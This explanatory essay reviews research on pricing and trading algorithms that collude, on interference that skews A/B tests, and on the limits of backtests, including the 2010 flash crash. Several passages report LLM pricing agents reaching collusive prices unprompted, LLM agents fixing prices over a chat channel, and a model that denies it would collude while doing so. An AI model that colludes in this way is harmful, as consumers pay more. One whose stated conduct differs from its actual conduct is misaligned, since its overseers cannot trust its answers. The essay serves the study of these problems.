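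It is less clear what the programs were doing. Once all the stations in a market had adopted them, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a rise. The programs could have learned to punish price cuts, or they could have followed a simple rule of matching any cut. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that fast automatic reactions can support high prices without any collusive strategy, because a firm gains little from a cut that its rivals will match at once. In the model, one firm with better technology can be enough to raise everyone's prices. The German data don't show that effect, but a single adopter could still raise prices in other markets.

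The researchers also could not see which software each station used. If two neighbours bought the same product, it might have used data from both to coordinate their prices directly. The German study is therefore strong evidence that the effect of pricing software depends on what competitors use, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to collude on their own.

Clark and Ershov propose that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before release and flag any that respond to a price cut with retaliation designed to keep prices high. This would catch an algorithm that already has a retaliation rule, but one that keeps learning after release may not have developed such a rule when it is tested.

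### Faster learners

In the early experiments, learning took too long to be a realistic threat. With middling settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is about 97 years if prices change every hour, as they do on average at German petrol stations. Prices start to rise well before the end, but den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) also objected that a firm choosing pricing software may not want a program that rivals can exploit while it is still learning. If no sensible firm would use Q-learning, high prices between two Q-learning sellers in an experiment give little reason to expect the same in real markets.

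Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, addressed the problem of speed by using a more modern method called soft actor-critic. One neural network estimates how profitable each price is, and another uses those estimates to choose prices. The result of charging one price also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates only one estimate at a time. In the same market as before, some pairs of sellers learned to sustain high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices are set hourly.

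However, the collusion was weaker and less reliable. Over 100 runs, the profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. Two sellers choosing prices at random would have had a gain of about 40%, so the average alone is not evidence of skill. The forced deviations are more informative. In 36% of them, the seller that cut its price ended up no better off. Frick's abstract gives this as 36% of simulations, but the figure counts the two sellers in each run separately, so the share of runs in which neither seller could gain from a cut is at most 36%.

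Frick's results also show a weakness in the forced-deviation test. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of the deviations were unprofitable, a larger share than at the end. Undercutting is also unprofitable at competitive prices, so a seller can pass the test without colluding. Passing the test is evidence of collusion only if prices are also high.

Where a price cut did raise profit, the gain was typically only hundredths of a per cent. An owner would hardly notice this, so high prices might last for some time even without effective punishment. Frick also tried another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, which passed a profit gain of 80% in around 5,000 periods, less than seven months of hourly pricing. Sellers using this method charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a competitor could have profited by undercutting them.

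These results address part of the objection from den Boer and colleagues, who accept that learning software can be a reasonable choice if it learns fast enough or its owner is patient. They don't address Dorner's complaint that the simulated markets are too simple. Frick's sellers have identical costs and steady demand, and no competitor enters or leaves. Results also depend on the software's design, so a finding about one learning method can't be assumed to hold for another. Frick reports that when Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave their sellers enough economic knowledge to work out what every other price would have earned, prices typically fell to the Nash level.

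### Sellers built on language models

Language models don't need the long training period because they already have general knowledge. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them into essentially the same two-seller market. In each period, the model received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a machine. The two sellers could not exchange messages.

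The researchers first tested several models alone, as the only seller in a market, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4 because it did best. This was a sensible check of whether a model could set prices at all, but it could not show how two would behave together. Pairs of GPT-4 sellers were charging prices above the competitive level within 300 periods.

How high prices went depended on the ending of the sellers' instructions, which were otherwise the same. The first version encouraged the model to explore different strategies but included the line "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second also encouraged exploration, including risky options, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the Nash level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes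 above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. When asked, models given the first version also answered that a lower price usually sells more, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

Neither sentence would worry a reviewer who read the instructions, and a shopkeeper could switch between them without suspecting that anything important had changed.

The models' notes may help explain why prices stayed high. Sellers with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affect behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an earlier period, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about the danger of a price war and deleted its other notes. The next price was higher by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The shifts were small,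 and deleting the other notes may have contributed to them, but their opposite directions suggest that the content of the plans mattered.

Sellers with the first version also reacted more strongly to each other. When the competitor's price was 1 lower, theirs was about 0.10 lower in the next period, compared with 0.02 for sellers with the second version. This is weaker evidence of punishment than Calvano and colleagues had, because they forced a deviation and this is a correlation in the price records.

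Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4, and also when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. The researchers list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI for pricing.

A cautious merchant might ask the model about collusion before using it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not, and that such arrangements are illegal in many places. ChatGPT clearly passes this single-system test, but its answer is a poor predictor of the prices it sets when competing with another model.

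### Rivals from another training run

All of these tests pair sellers that have learned together or adjusted to each other over many periods. Firms presumably train their software in a simulation first and then release it into a market with sellers it has never met. To test the effect of this change, Calvano and colleagues paired sellers that had finished learning with new partners from other sessions and switched off random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because most of what each seller had learned about coordinating worked only with its original partner.

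Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn studied the same problem in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) and called it overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training data instead of something general. Their pricing algorithms had fitted their rules to the behavior of the rivals they trained with, and collusion became unstable when those rivals changed. Testing a program only against its training partners can therefore greatly overstate the risk of collusion at release, while testing it alone can miss that risk altogether.

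But when Calvano and colleagues let the new pairs keep learning, the profit gain recovered in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken, though it ended somewhat lower than before. A short test against unfamiliar rivals would measure the drop but end before the recovery.

Firms could also avoid the dip, deliberately or not. When Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn restricted what their sellers could observe, the sellers had fewer quirks to adapt to. They then colluded almost as well with new rivals as with their training partners, and did better with fixed rules than when they kept learning. The researchers conclude that firms might collude by agreeing only on broad ideas for designing their software. Competitors that buy from the same supplier may have similar designs even without an agreement.

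Whether pricing algorithms keep prices high together probably depends a great deal on how long the same sellers face each other. Two petrol stations on the same road may compete for years, which gives their software time to adjust, whereas sellers on an online marketplace come and go. When Calvano and colleagues had one seller enter and leave at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the profit gain dropped below 60% and price cuts were profitable more often, but prices remained far from competitive.

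## Why do live experiments mislead when rival algorithms adapt?

A company that distrusts simulated rivals can test its software against real ones. It runs the new version on a random share of its live traffic and the old version on the rest, then compares the two groups. This largely closes the population gap, since the co-players are the ones in the market. It doesn't close the reaction gap, and it adds a new problem because the two groups share a market and can change each other's results.

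### Ad auctions and A/B tests

Much of the evidence comes from online advertising, where advertisers commonly leave the bidding to software. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the ad space in a fraction of a second. Each advertiser gives its software a budget and the value of a click, and the software chooses a bid for every auction. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the next-highest bid in a second-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, estimate that the New York Times website alone showed over 25 million ads a day in late 2021, even if each page carried only one ad.

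Companies usually try out changes to such systems with an A/B test. They assign units, which may be users, ads, sellers or whole auctions, at random to a treatment group that gets the change or a control group that doesn't. Write Yᵢ(z) for the outcome of unit i when z lists which units get the treatment. The company wants to know the average of

Yᵢ(everyone treated) − Yᵢ(no one treated),

but during the test it observes neither situation. It observes a mixed market and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. On average this gives the right answer if each unit's outcome depends only on its own assignment. When one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome, statisticians speak of interference, and the subtraction can go wrong.

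### A hundred clicks

Suppose visitors to a page click on 100 ads a day, whatever the ads look like. The company gives half the ads a more eye-catching design. The treated ads get 60 clicks and the control ads get 40, so the test shows a lift of 50%. When the company gives every ad the new design, each half gets 50 clicks, as it did before the test, and the lift is zero. The treated ads had taken ten clicks from the control ads, and the test counted them twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) calls this cannibalization bias, a term from marketing.

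A smaller trial doesn't help. If only 1% of the ads get the new design, each still draws 50% more clicks than an old ad. This measured lift is what one advertiser gains by changing first, but it doesn't predict what happens when everyone changes.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety measure. Suppose scammers make 100 attempts a day on a marketplace, and the operator gives half the accounts an AI agent that is harder to fool. Some scammers move to easier targets, so the protected accounts get 40 attempts a day, a third fewer than the 60 on the other accounts. Once every account has the new agent, the site has no easier targets, and if the scammers still make 100 attempts a day, each half gets 50 again.

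Interference can also hide an effect. In *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, Wang describes an experiment in which eBay advised some sellers not to set their prices too high. Buyers might switch from control sellers to the cheaper treated ones, which would exaggerate the benefit to eBay. But control sellers who watch their competitors might also cut their prices, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

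A live experiment can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose each of many competing products sells 60 − 10p + 6r units, where p is its own price and r is the average price of the others. If every product is priced at 5, each brings in 200. If every price rises to 6, each brings in 216, an increase of 8%. But if a test raises the price of only half the products, r is 5.5 for all of them. The treated products then bring in 198 and the control products 215, so the test shows an 8% loss. Someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that these sellers had nothing to gain from higher prices.

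### How large the error can be

In 2014 Blake and Coey examined an email marketing experiment on eBay. Bidders who received the email competed in the same auctions as bidders who didn't, so they could win items the others would otherwise have bought. Comparing the two groups directly exaggerated the email's effect by a factor of about two, according to Holtz and Aral (2020), in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments*.

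Basse, Azari Soufiani and Lambert (2016), in *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments*, give a small example of how the error arises in a first-price auction. Four advertisers would each bid 5 under the old rules and 6 under the new ones, so the true effect on revenue is 1. The tester assigns each advertiser to a group by coin toss. In 15 of the 16 possible assignments at least one advertiser is in the treatment group, and a treated advertiser wins and pays 6. The control group pays nothing, so the test credits the whole payment to the new rules. Basse and colleagues put the average error at about 4.3, more than four times the true effect. (Their calculation leaves out a weighting that their own general formula requires. With it, the error would be about 9.6.)

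Limited budgets also distort live experiments. Many advertisers can't afford every auction they are eligible for, so the exchange drops them from some, which engineers call throttling. Basse and colleagues simulated tests of a new throttling rule in which each advertiser drew on a single budget for both the treatment and control groups. The estimated effect on revenue was roughly zero, whatever the true effect was. More data would not have helped, since the error hardly changed with the number of auctions. An exchange could therefore adopt a damaging rule because of a very precise but wrong estimate.

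None of these errors requires anyone to learn. The bidders in Basse and colleagues' example follow fixed rules, and the scammers only need to notice which accounts are easier targets.

### When rivals are experimenting too

A company is rarely the only one running tests. *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (Waisman, Sahni and colleagues, 2019) studies advertisers who experiment at the same time. An advertiser who ignores the others' experiments measures an effect averaged over the mix of competition during the test, which is of limited use if competition varies.

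The problem gets worse when every company acts automatically on its experimental results. *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies two sellers, each running a program that experiments with prices and gradually settles on the most profitable one. Unlike the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues, these programs don't take the rival's price into account, so they treat any change in sales that the rival causes as random noise.

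The program is a standard one called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In its basic form it scores every price by

average profit so far at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the current period and n is how often the program has charged that price. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. In each period it charges the price with the highest score. A seller with no competitors will find its best price this way, so the program would pass a test on its own.

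In the main simulations, sellers have no costs, and a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units. When both charge the Nash price of 0.40, each earns 0.144 per period. The monopoly price is 0.80. Hansen and colleagues varied the random noise in each period's profit and recorded prices after two million periods.

| Noise in each period's profit | Median long-run price | Runs with the two prices less than 0.01 apart |
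|---|---|---|
| up to ±10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| up to ±2.5 | 0.48 | 7% |
| up to ±1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| up to ±0.4 | 0.70 | 54% |
| up to ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

Prices end up high when there is little noise. The last column points to the reason, which is that the two programs' experiments fall into step. Hansen and colleagues explain the consequence in an online appendix, using a simpler seller that fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. If the two sellers' past prices are unrelated, the line has the correct slope, −0.9, and both sellers arrive at 0.40. If the prices have always moved together, each increase in a seller's own price came with an increase in its rival's, which sent some customers back. The line then has a slope of −0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3. Demand looks only a third as sensitive to price as it is, and the best price appears to be 0.48 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.80, the monopoly price. (The abstract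 of the main paper describes this as overestimating price sensitivity. The sensitivity is a negative number, and the error moves it up towards zero.)

Hansen and colleagues prove that separate programs move together in a case with two prices and no noise. Each program tries each price once in the first two periods. If they try the same price at the same time, both have the same record. If they try opposite prices, each has charged the high price against a low one and the low price against a high one, so their records are again identical. From the third period on, two identical programs with identical records always choose the same price. They then compare only the profit when both charge the high price with the profit when both charge the low price, and the high price earns more. Over time the share of periods at the low price falls to zero, although either seller could earn more at any moment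 by undercutting.

Large random shocks prevent this by giving the two programs different experiences early on, while they still have little data. Hansen and colleagues don't establish exactly how much noise is enough. Their result is awkward for experiment designers, who usually try to remove noise. A program that added its own randomness did much better. It charged a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the price with the best average. Two such sellers stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

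Real data show a hint of the same pattern. Hansen and colleagues looked at the top two sellers of each of 830 products on Amazon. For products with the steadiest demand, which they judged from the flow of new reviews, those sellers' prices were higher relative to other sellers' and seemed to move together more, though only the difference in price level was statistically significant. They could not see costs or which programs the sellers used, and they don't claim that synchronized experiments caused the pattern.

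Much cruder software can produce the same problem. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, model sellers who at first set prices independently at random. Each seller then fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, charges the optimal price according to that line, and refits the line after every period. If the sellers' early prices were fairly similar and on the same side of the Nash price, their later prices move in the same direction. This creates the correlation that the random prices lacked, and the sellers end up above the Nash price. When all sellers start from the same average price, with little variation around it, they reach the monopoly price in the long run if that average is below the Nash price. If it is between the Nash and monopoly prices, they stay where they started.

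Demand in this model includes random shocks, so market noise is not a general safeguard. Continued independent variation in the sellers' own prices may be a better safeguard. Baek and colleagues report that in two other recent papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, sellers who kept making small independent price changes converged to the Nash price. That protection depends on the changes being independent. Prices can also move together because sellers use the same AI model, as in a paper by Cao and Hu that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) discusses.

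### What bidding programs learn from auction rules

An exchange changing its auction format faces a similar difficulty, because bidding programs learn to behave differently under different rules. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two Q-learning bidders who both value an item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price ones. Theory predicts the same revenue in both formats, since the only one-shot Nash equilibrium is for both bidders to bid 0.95.

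These programs keep no record of who bid what, so they can't be carrying out threats. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the low bids to the way the programs recover from experiments. Suppose both bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 per auction on average. One tries 0.25, wins every auction and earns 0.75. The other earns nothing, tries various bids and may also land on 0.25. Each then earns 0.375, a little less than the earnings it has stored for 0.20, and both tend to drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the loser's bid and so gains nothing by lowering its own. Bids there climb to the top and stay there.

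The effect disappeared when the simulated exchange gave bidders the lowest bid that would have won, and first-price bids rose close to the Nash level. A program can use this information to calculate what every possible bid would have earned. If 0.20 would have lost to 0.25, the program lowers its estimate for 0.20, which would otherwise stay too high. Google began giving buyers this kind of information in 2019, when it moved its display ad auctions from second-price to first-price.

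As with the pricing programs, a test against a fixed opponent would have missed this. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the low bids depended on settings such as the programs' starting values.

A different kind of bidder can reverse the ranking of the two auction formats. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) used programs whose average result approaches that of the best fixed bid in hindsight. One bidder valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. In a second-price auction, the first should win and pay 0.5, but it paid only about 0.27 on average. The second bidder soon lost every time, and because all losing bids earn nothing, its program didn't learn to favor high ones. Its bids stayed spread out below 0.5, and the winner paid whatever the loser bid. In first-price auctions,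 the winner paid about 0.5. When both bidders valued the item at 1, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's market, first-price bids rose to the competitive level, although very slowly.

So an exchange that tests a new format against this year's bidding software may get the opposite answer from next year's.

The owners of the programs can adapt as well. Suppose a bidder in the second-price auction values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. The bidder always loses if it gives its program the true value, but if it claims a value of 1, it always wins and pays about 0.27, which leaves a profit. In a simulated sale of two ad slots to bidders with equal values, the exchange kept 31% of the total value when owners were truthful and 11% once both had learned to misreport. A trial that ended before owners learned to misreport would show little of that loss.

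Bidders built on language models can interfere with each other more directly, by exchanging messages. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could communicate, and mixing different models did not always reduce collusion. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes games with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. No one told the models to coordinate, but all 13 in its table sometimes used the channel to fix prices. The share of games with a high "illegality score" ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Another language model assigned the scores, and the market was a simplified game, so the exact rates don't mean much. Even occasional messages of this kind are a serious problem for an A/B test. If a treated agent persuades the control agents to raise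 their prices from 50 to 60 along with its own, customers pay 20% more, but the measured effect is zero.

### Repairs

Cluster randomisation puts units that affect each other into the same group. At eBay, Wang's team assigned whole product categories to treatment or control instead of individual sellers, reasoning that phone sellers compete with each other but not with shoe sellers. Categories must be broad enough that buyers rarely move between them, but narrow enough that there are many to compare. eBay had about 10,000 categories of very unequal size, and the largest, DVDs and Blu-ray discs, sold nearly twice as many items as the next. The result could therefore depend on which group the largest categories were assigned to by chance. Wang's team reduced this noise more than tenfold by adjusting for each category's earlier sales.

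Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured how much cluster randomization reduces this bias by running two experiments side by side on Airbnb. Both tested an increase in the fees that hosts pay. They randomized individual listings in a quarter of the clusters and whole clusters in the rest. Randomizing by listing gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing from the higher fee. Randomizing by cluster gave an estimate 19.76% smaller, about 0.28. Interference probably accounts for a larger share of the first estimate than that, because guests can also choose between listings in different clusters.

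Clustering makes estimates less precise. In an earlier simulation with Airbnb data, Holtz and Aral found that it cut the bias by up to 62% but could increase the typical error of a single experiment by up to 75%, because there were far fewer clusters than listings. A company might not be able to detect an effect of a fraction of a per cent.

In auctions, the natural cluster is the auction itself. Basse and colleagues prove that if every bidder in an auction is in the same group, the estimated effect of a change in bidding rules is correct on average, provided that either no advertiser's budget runs short or every advertiser spends its full budget. For changes in throttling, they recommend a budget-split design, which gives each advertiser one budget for treatment auctions and another for control auctions. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated the error that had made every effect look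 like zero. But if an advertiser's program learns from all its auctions together, what it learns in one group will still affect how it bids in the other.

In a switchback design, the whole market gets one version at a time, and the order of the new and old versions is random. This avoids competition between treated and control units, but effects can carry over from one period to the next. Holtz and colleagues point out that Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before booking, so a guest may see one version and book under the other. When co-players learn, the carryover includes whatever they learned in the previous period. Seller B's weekly alternation against the copying seller was in effect a switchback whose periods were too short.

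Holtz and colleagues conclude that no design works everywhere. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) adds that operational constraints often rule out the designs that would address interference in a marketplace.

### Rivals that adapt after the experiment

Cluster randomisation can capture some adaptation. A trial that gave pricing software to every petrol station in a town could have found the rise in margins seen in Germany, if it had run long enough for the programs to adjust to each other.

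But all of these designs measure how co-players behave during the experiment, and the experiment affects their incentive to change. Suppose a new trading agent costs a rival 20 a week in each market where the two meet, and the rival could fix the weakness by spending 10,000 on better software. During a trial in 10 of 1,000 markets, the rival loses 200 a week, so the fix would take 50 weeks to pay for itself. The rival probably does nothing, and may not even notice the loss. After a full launch it loses 20,000 a week, and the fix pays for itself in half a week. Even a perfectly randomised trial with no interference between markets could therefore fail to measure the effect of the rival's new software, because the rival has little reason to build it before the full launch.

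Running the trial for longer helps only if rivals would respond to a trial of that size. A larger trial gives them more reason to respond but exposes more people to any harm, and a full-scale launch leaves no control group. A company could keep a small control group permanently, but the rivals' new software would reach that group too. Suppose an old agent causes harm in 2% of its dealings and a new one in 1%. After the launch, rivals adapt in ways that add 3 percentage points to both. The rate is then 5% in the control group and 4% for the new agent, so the comparison still favours the new agent by one point, even though its rate of harm is twice the old agent's rate before the launch.

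## What has algorithmic trading learned about testing before release?

Trading firms have faced this problem for decades, because their programs trade shares among rival programs that track the same prices. A mistake can cost a firm millions within minutes, so firms have good reason to test carefully, and they mostly do so with recorded prices or simulated markets.

### Recorded prices

A backtest runs a strategy on recorded prices. The test software steps through a past period, gives the strategy only the information a trader could have had at each moment, fills its orders at recorded prices and adds up the profit after fees. The record is the same every time, so a firm can compare hundreds of strategies on it.

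The record doesn't change in response to the strategy's own orders. Suppose it shows 2,000 shares on offer at 100.00, another 3,000 at 100.01 and 5,000 at 100.02. A strategy that buys 10,000 shares pays 100.013 on average, and a careful backtest charges it that price. A moment later the record again shows 2,000 shares at 100.00, because nobody actually bought them. If the strategy buys again, the backtest lets it buy the same shares a second time. In a real market, sellers who noticed the buying would probably have raised their prices.

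Firms often correct for this with a formula for market impact, which estimates how far an order of a given size moves the price. The estimate comes from earlier orders, so it describes how other traders reacted to them on average. The Lucas critique applies as soon as the new strategy trades in a way that others haven't seen.

### Simulated markets

Trading strategies can also be tested in a market of simulated traders who react to them. In ABIDES, a simulator that Byrd, Hybinette and Balch introduced in 2019, an exchange program matches orders from as many as tens of thousands of trading agents, with a delay on each message. Some agents buy when the price falls below their own estimate of the asset's value, some follow trends, and some offer to trade with both buyers and sellers. A tester can run the same simulated day twice with the same random numbers, once with the new strategy and once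 without it. The difference between the runs is the strategy's effect on the market, which nobody can observe directly in a real market. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch et al., 2019) notes that simulated traders may not behave realistically. Replaying real market records avoids that problem, but the replayed market barely reacts to the strategy.

To make simulated traders more realistic, testers calibrate them, adjusting their rules until the simulated prices resemble real ones in features such as how often large moves occur. Calibration can expose a bad simulator, but very different traders can produce the same statistics, so a good match doesn't show that the simulated traders would react correctly to a new strategy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random,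 restricted only by a rule against loss-making trades. Their markets allocated goods almost as efficiently as markets of human traders, but this doesn't show that people bid at random.

A better check is to compare how prices in the simulator react to orders with how real prices reacted. A firm can do this if it has sent thousands of real orders for, say, 1,000 shares. A close match supports claims about orders of similar size and kind, but it is weak evidence about an order 50 times larger, or about how rival trading programs will behave after their owners rewrite them.

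### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC (2010). At 2:32 pm, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

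High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. Regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, according to the FOW trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, and the selling program's rule set its speed according to volume.

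A simplified model with invented numbers shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. The volume in minute t is then

Vₜ = 10,000 + k × 0.09 × Vₜ₋₁.

| Setting | Volume per minute near the end of the sale | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
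| Backtest on recorded volume | 10,000 | 84 minutes |
| k = 1 | 11,000 | 76 minutes |
| k = 5 | 18,200 | 47 minutes |
| k = 10 | 81,000 | 16 minutes |

When k is 12 or more, the volume keeps growing until the program has sold everything. The backtest produces the same result for every k, since the recorded volume doesn't change. A tester would conclude from the backtest that the program sells steadily and slowly.

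The real sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same fund company took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, but that time it used human traders and several programs that took price and time into account. Over the 36 minutes of the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, according to a 2014 version of a study by Kirilenko and colleagues.

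The feedback was probably weaker than the 9% rule suggests. Themis Trading, a brokerage that criticises high-speed trading, calculates from the regulators' figures that traders exchanged about 424,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 alone. Nine per cent of that is about 38,000, but the program sold only about 35,000 from 2:32 to 2:45, so it fell short of its target. Researchers also disagree about how the crash spread. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down.

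*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the study, uses records of every account that traded the contract that day and on the three days before. It classifies 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and measures how their holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. It found no significant overall change in this pattern while prices were falling. This suggests that a test of one program under normal conditions could have described its behaviour correctly and still missed its part in a crash, though the finding doesn't prove that every program behaved as usual. The earlier version of the study concludes that these traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse.

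Their combined holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale. A simulator calibrated on the three calmer days might have matched the record equally well whether its traders stopped buying at 4,000 contracts or never stopped. The two versions would give very different forecasts for a sale of 75,000.

By 2:45:28, offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level. The pause may well have helped, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. But the pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from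 their 2:40 level.

### Many funds with similar strategies

Three years before the flash crash, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily in the same week. To study the losses, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of that kind, which buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August, although the stock market rose on the first two of those days. A fund that used it and borrowed enough to hold $8 of positions for every $1 of capital would have lost about a quarter of its capital over the three days. On 10 August the strategy gained 5.92%.

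Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. This pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had bet against. Those funds then lost money and cut their positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction. When the selling stopped, prices bounced back. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred this from the simulated strategy without seeing the funds' positions.

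A backtest could have misled each of these funds even if the fund's own orders were too small to move prices. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of more than 1% a day in the mid-1990s but less than 0.2% by 2007. Competition from funds with similar ideas is one likely reason, and lower returns also give funds a reason to borrow more. The older data came from a market with fewer such funds, so it contained no example of many of them selling at once. A population gap grew over the years, and then a reaction gap opened within days.

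In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its staff had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, where an old function started sending out unwanted orders. Testing the software exactly as installed could have caught the fault, even with no rival traders in the test, so the case is not evidence that single-system tests fail among adaptive agents.

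### Traders that learn

None of these cases required software that learns. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied trading software that does learn, using the same Q-learning method as the pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the traders can gain. Two traders know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 112, and each unit that either buys raises the price by 1. The table gives their profits, with trader 1's first.

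| | Trader 2 buys 3 | Trader 2 buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 buys 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| Trader 1 buys 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If both buy 4, the price rises to 108 and each earns 16. If both buy only 3, the price rises to 106 and each earns 18, but either could gain by buying more. The two-seller market has the same structure. Buying less also leaves the price further from the true value, which matters to everyone who relies on market prices for information.

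In the full model, a new asset trades in every period and the informed traders know its value v. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group of investors ignores news about the asset and trades against any move away from its usual price, buying when the price p is low and selling when it is high. Finally, a market maker sets the price to minimise the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²,

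where y is the total order from informed and noise traders, z is the order from the third group, and θ is the weight on pricing errors. The first term is the cost of holding whatever the others don't take. Each learning trader sees the current value of the asset, along with the price and value from the previous period.

The traders earned more than the competitive profit across a wide range of settings, and they did so in two ways. The first relied on punishment. If the last price had moved further than restrained trading would explain, both traders traded aggressively for about two periods and then went back to restraint. With two traders and little noise, this gave them about 75% of the possible gain from collusion, on the same scale as Calvano and colleagues' profit gain. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

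Dou and colleagues checked for punishment by adding unexpected noise orders of different sizes. Orders equal to 0.25% of a trader's usual order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similar bursts of aggressive trading, as one would expect if the traders react to a threshold. The extra orders came from outside, so neither trader had done anything to deserve punishment. When the researchers hid the previous price from the traders, the gain from collusion fell to zero.

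In the second route, both traders make the same learning error. Suppose a trader places a large buy order just as the noise traders happen to buy heavily. The price jumps, the trader loses a lot, and its estimate of the value of such orders falls so far that it rarely places them again. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the trader makes a large profit and overrates such orders, but it then places more of them and corrects the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially on large orders. Both traders end up too cautious, which is profitable as long as they both are.

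Dou and colleagues call the first route, punishment, "artificial intelligence" and the second, the learning error, "artificial stupidity". Punishment depends on prices that reveal what the other trader did, so it appears when noise is low and the third group of investors is large. When noise is high, random orders hide the traders' actions. When the third group is small, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from orders, so informed traders have to keep their orders small and noise again dominates the price. In both cases, collusion comes from the learning error instead. With a large third group, the gain from collusion is highest when noise is very low or very high.

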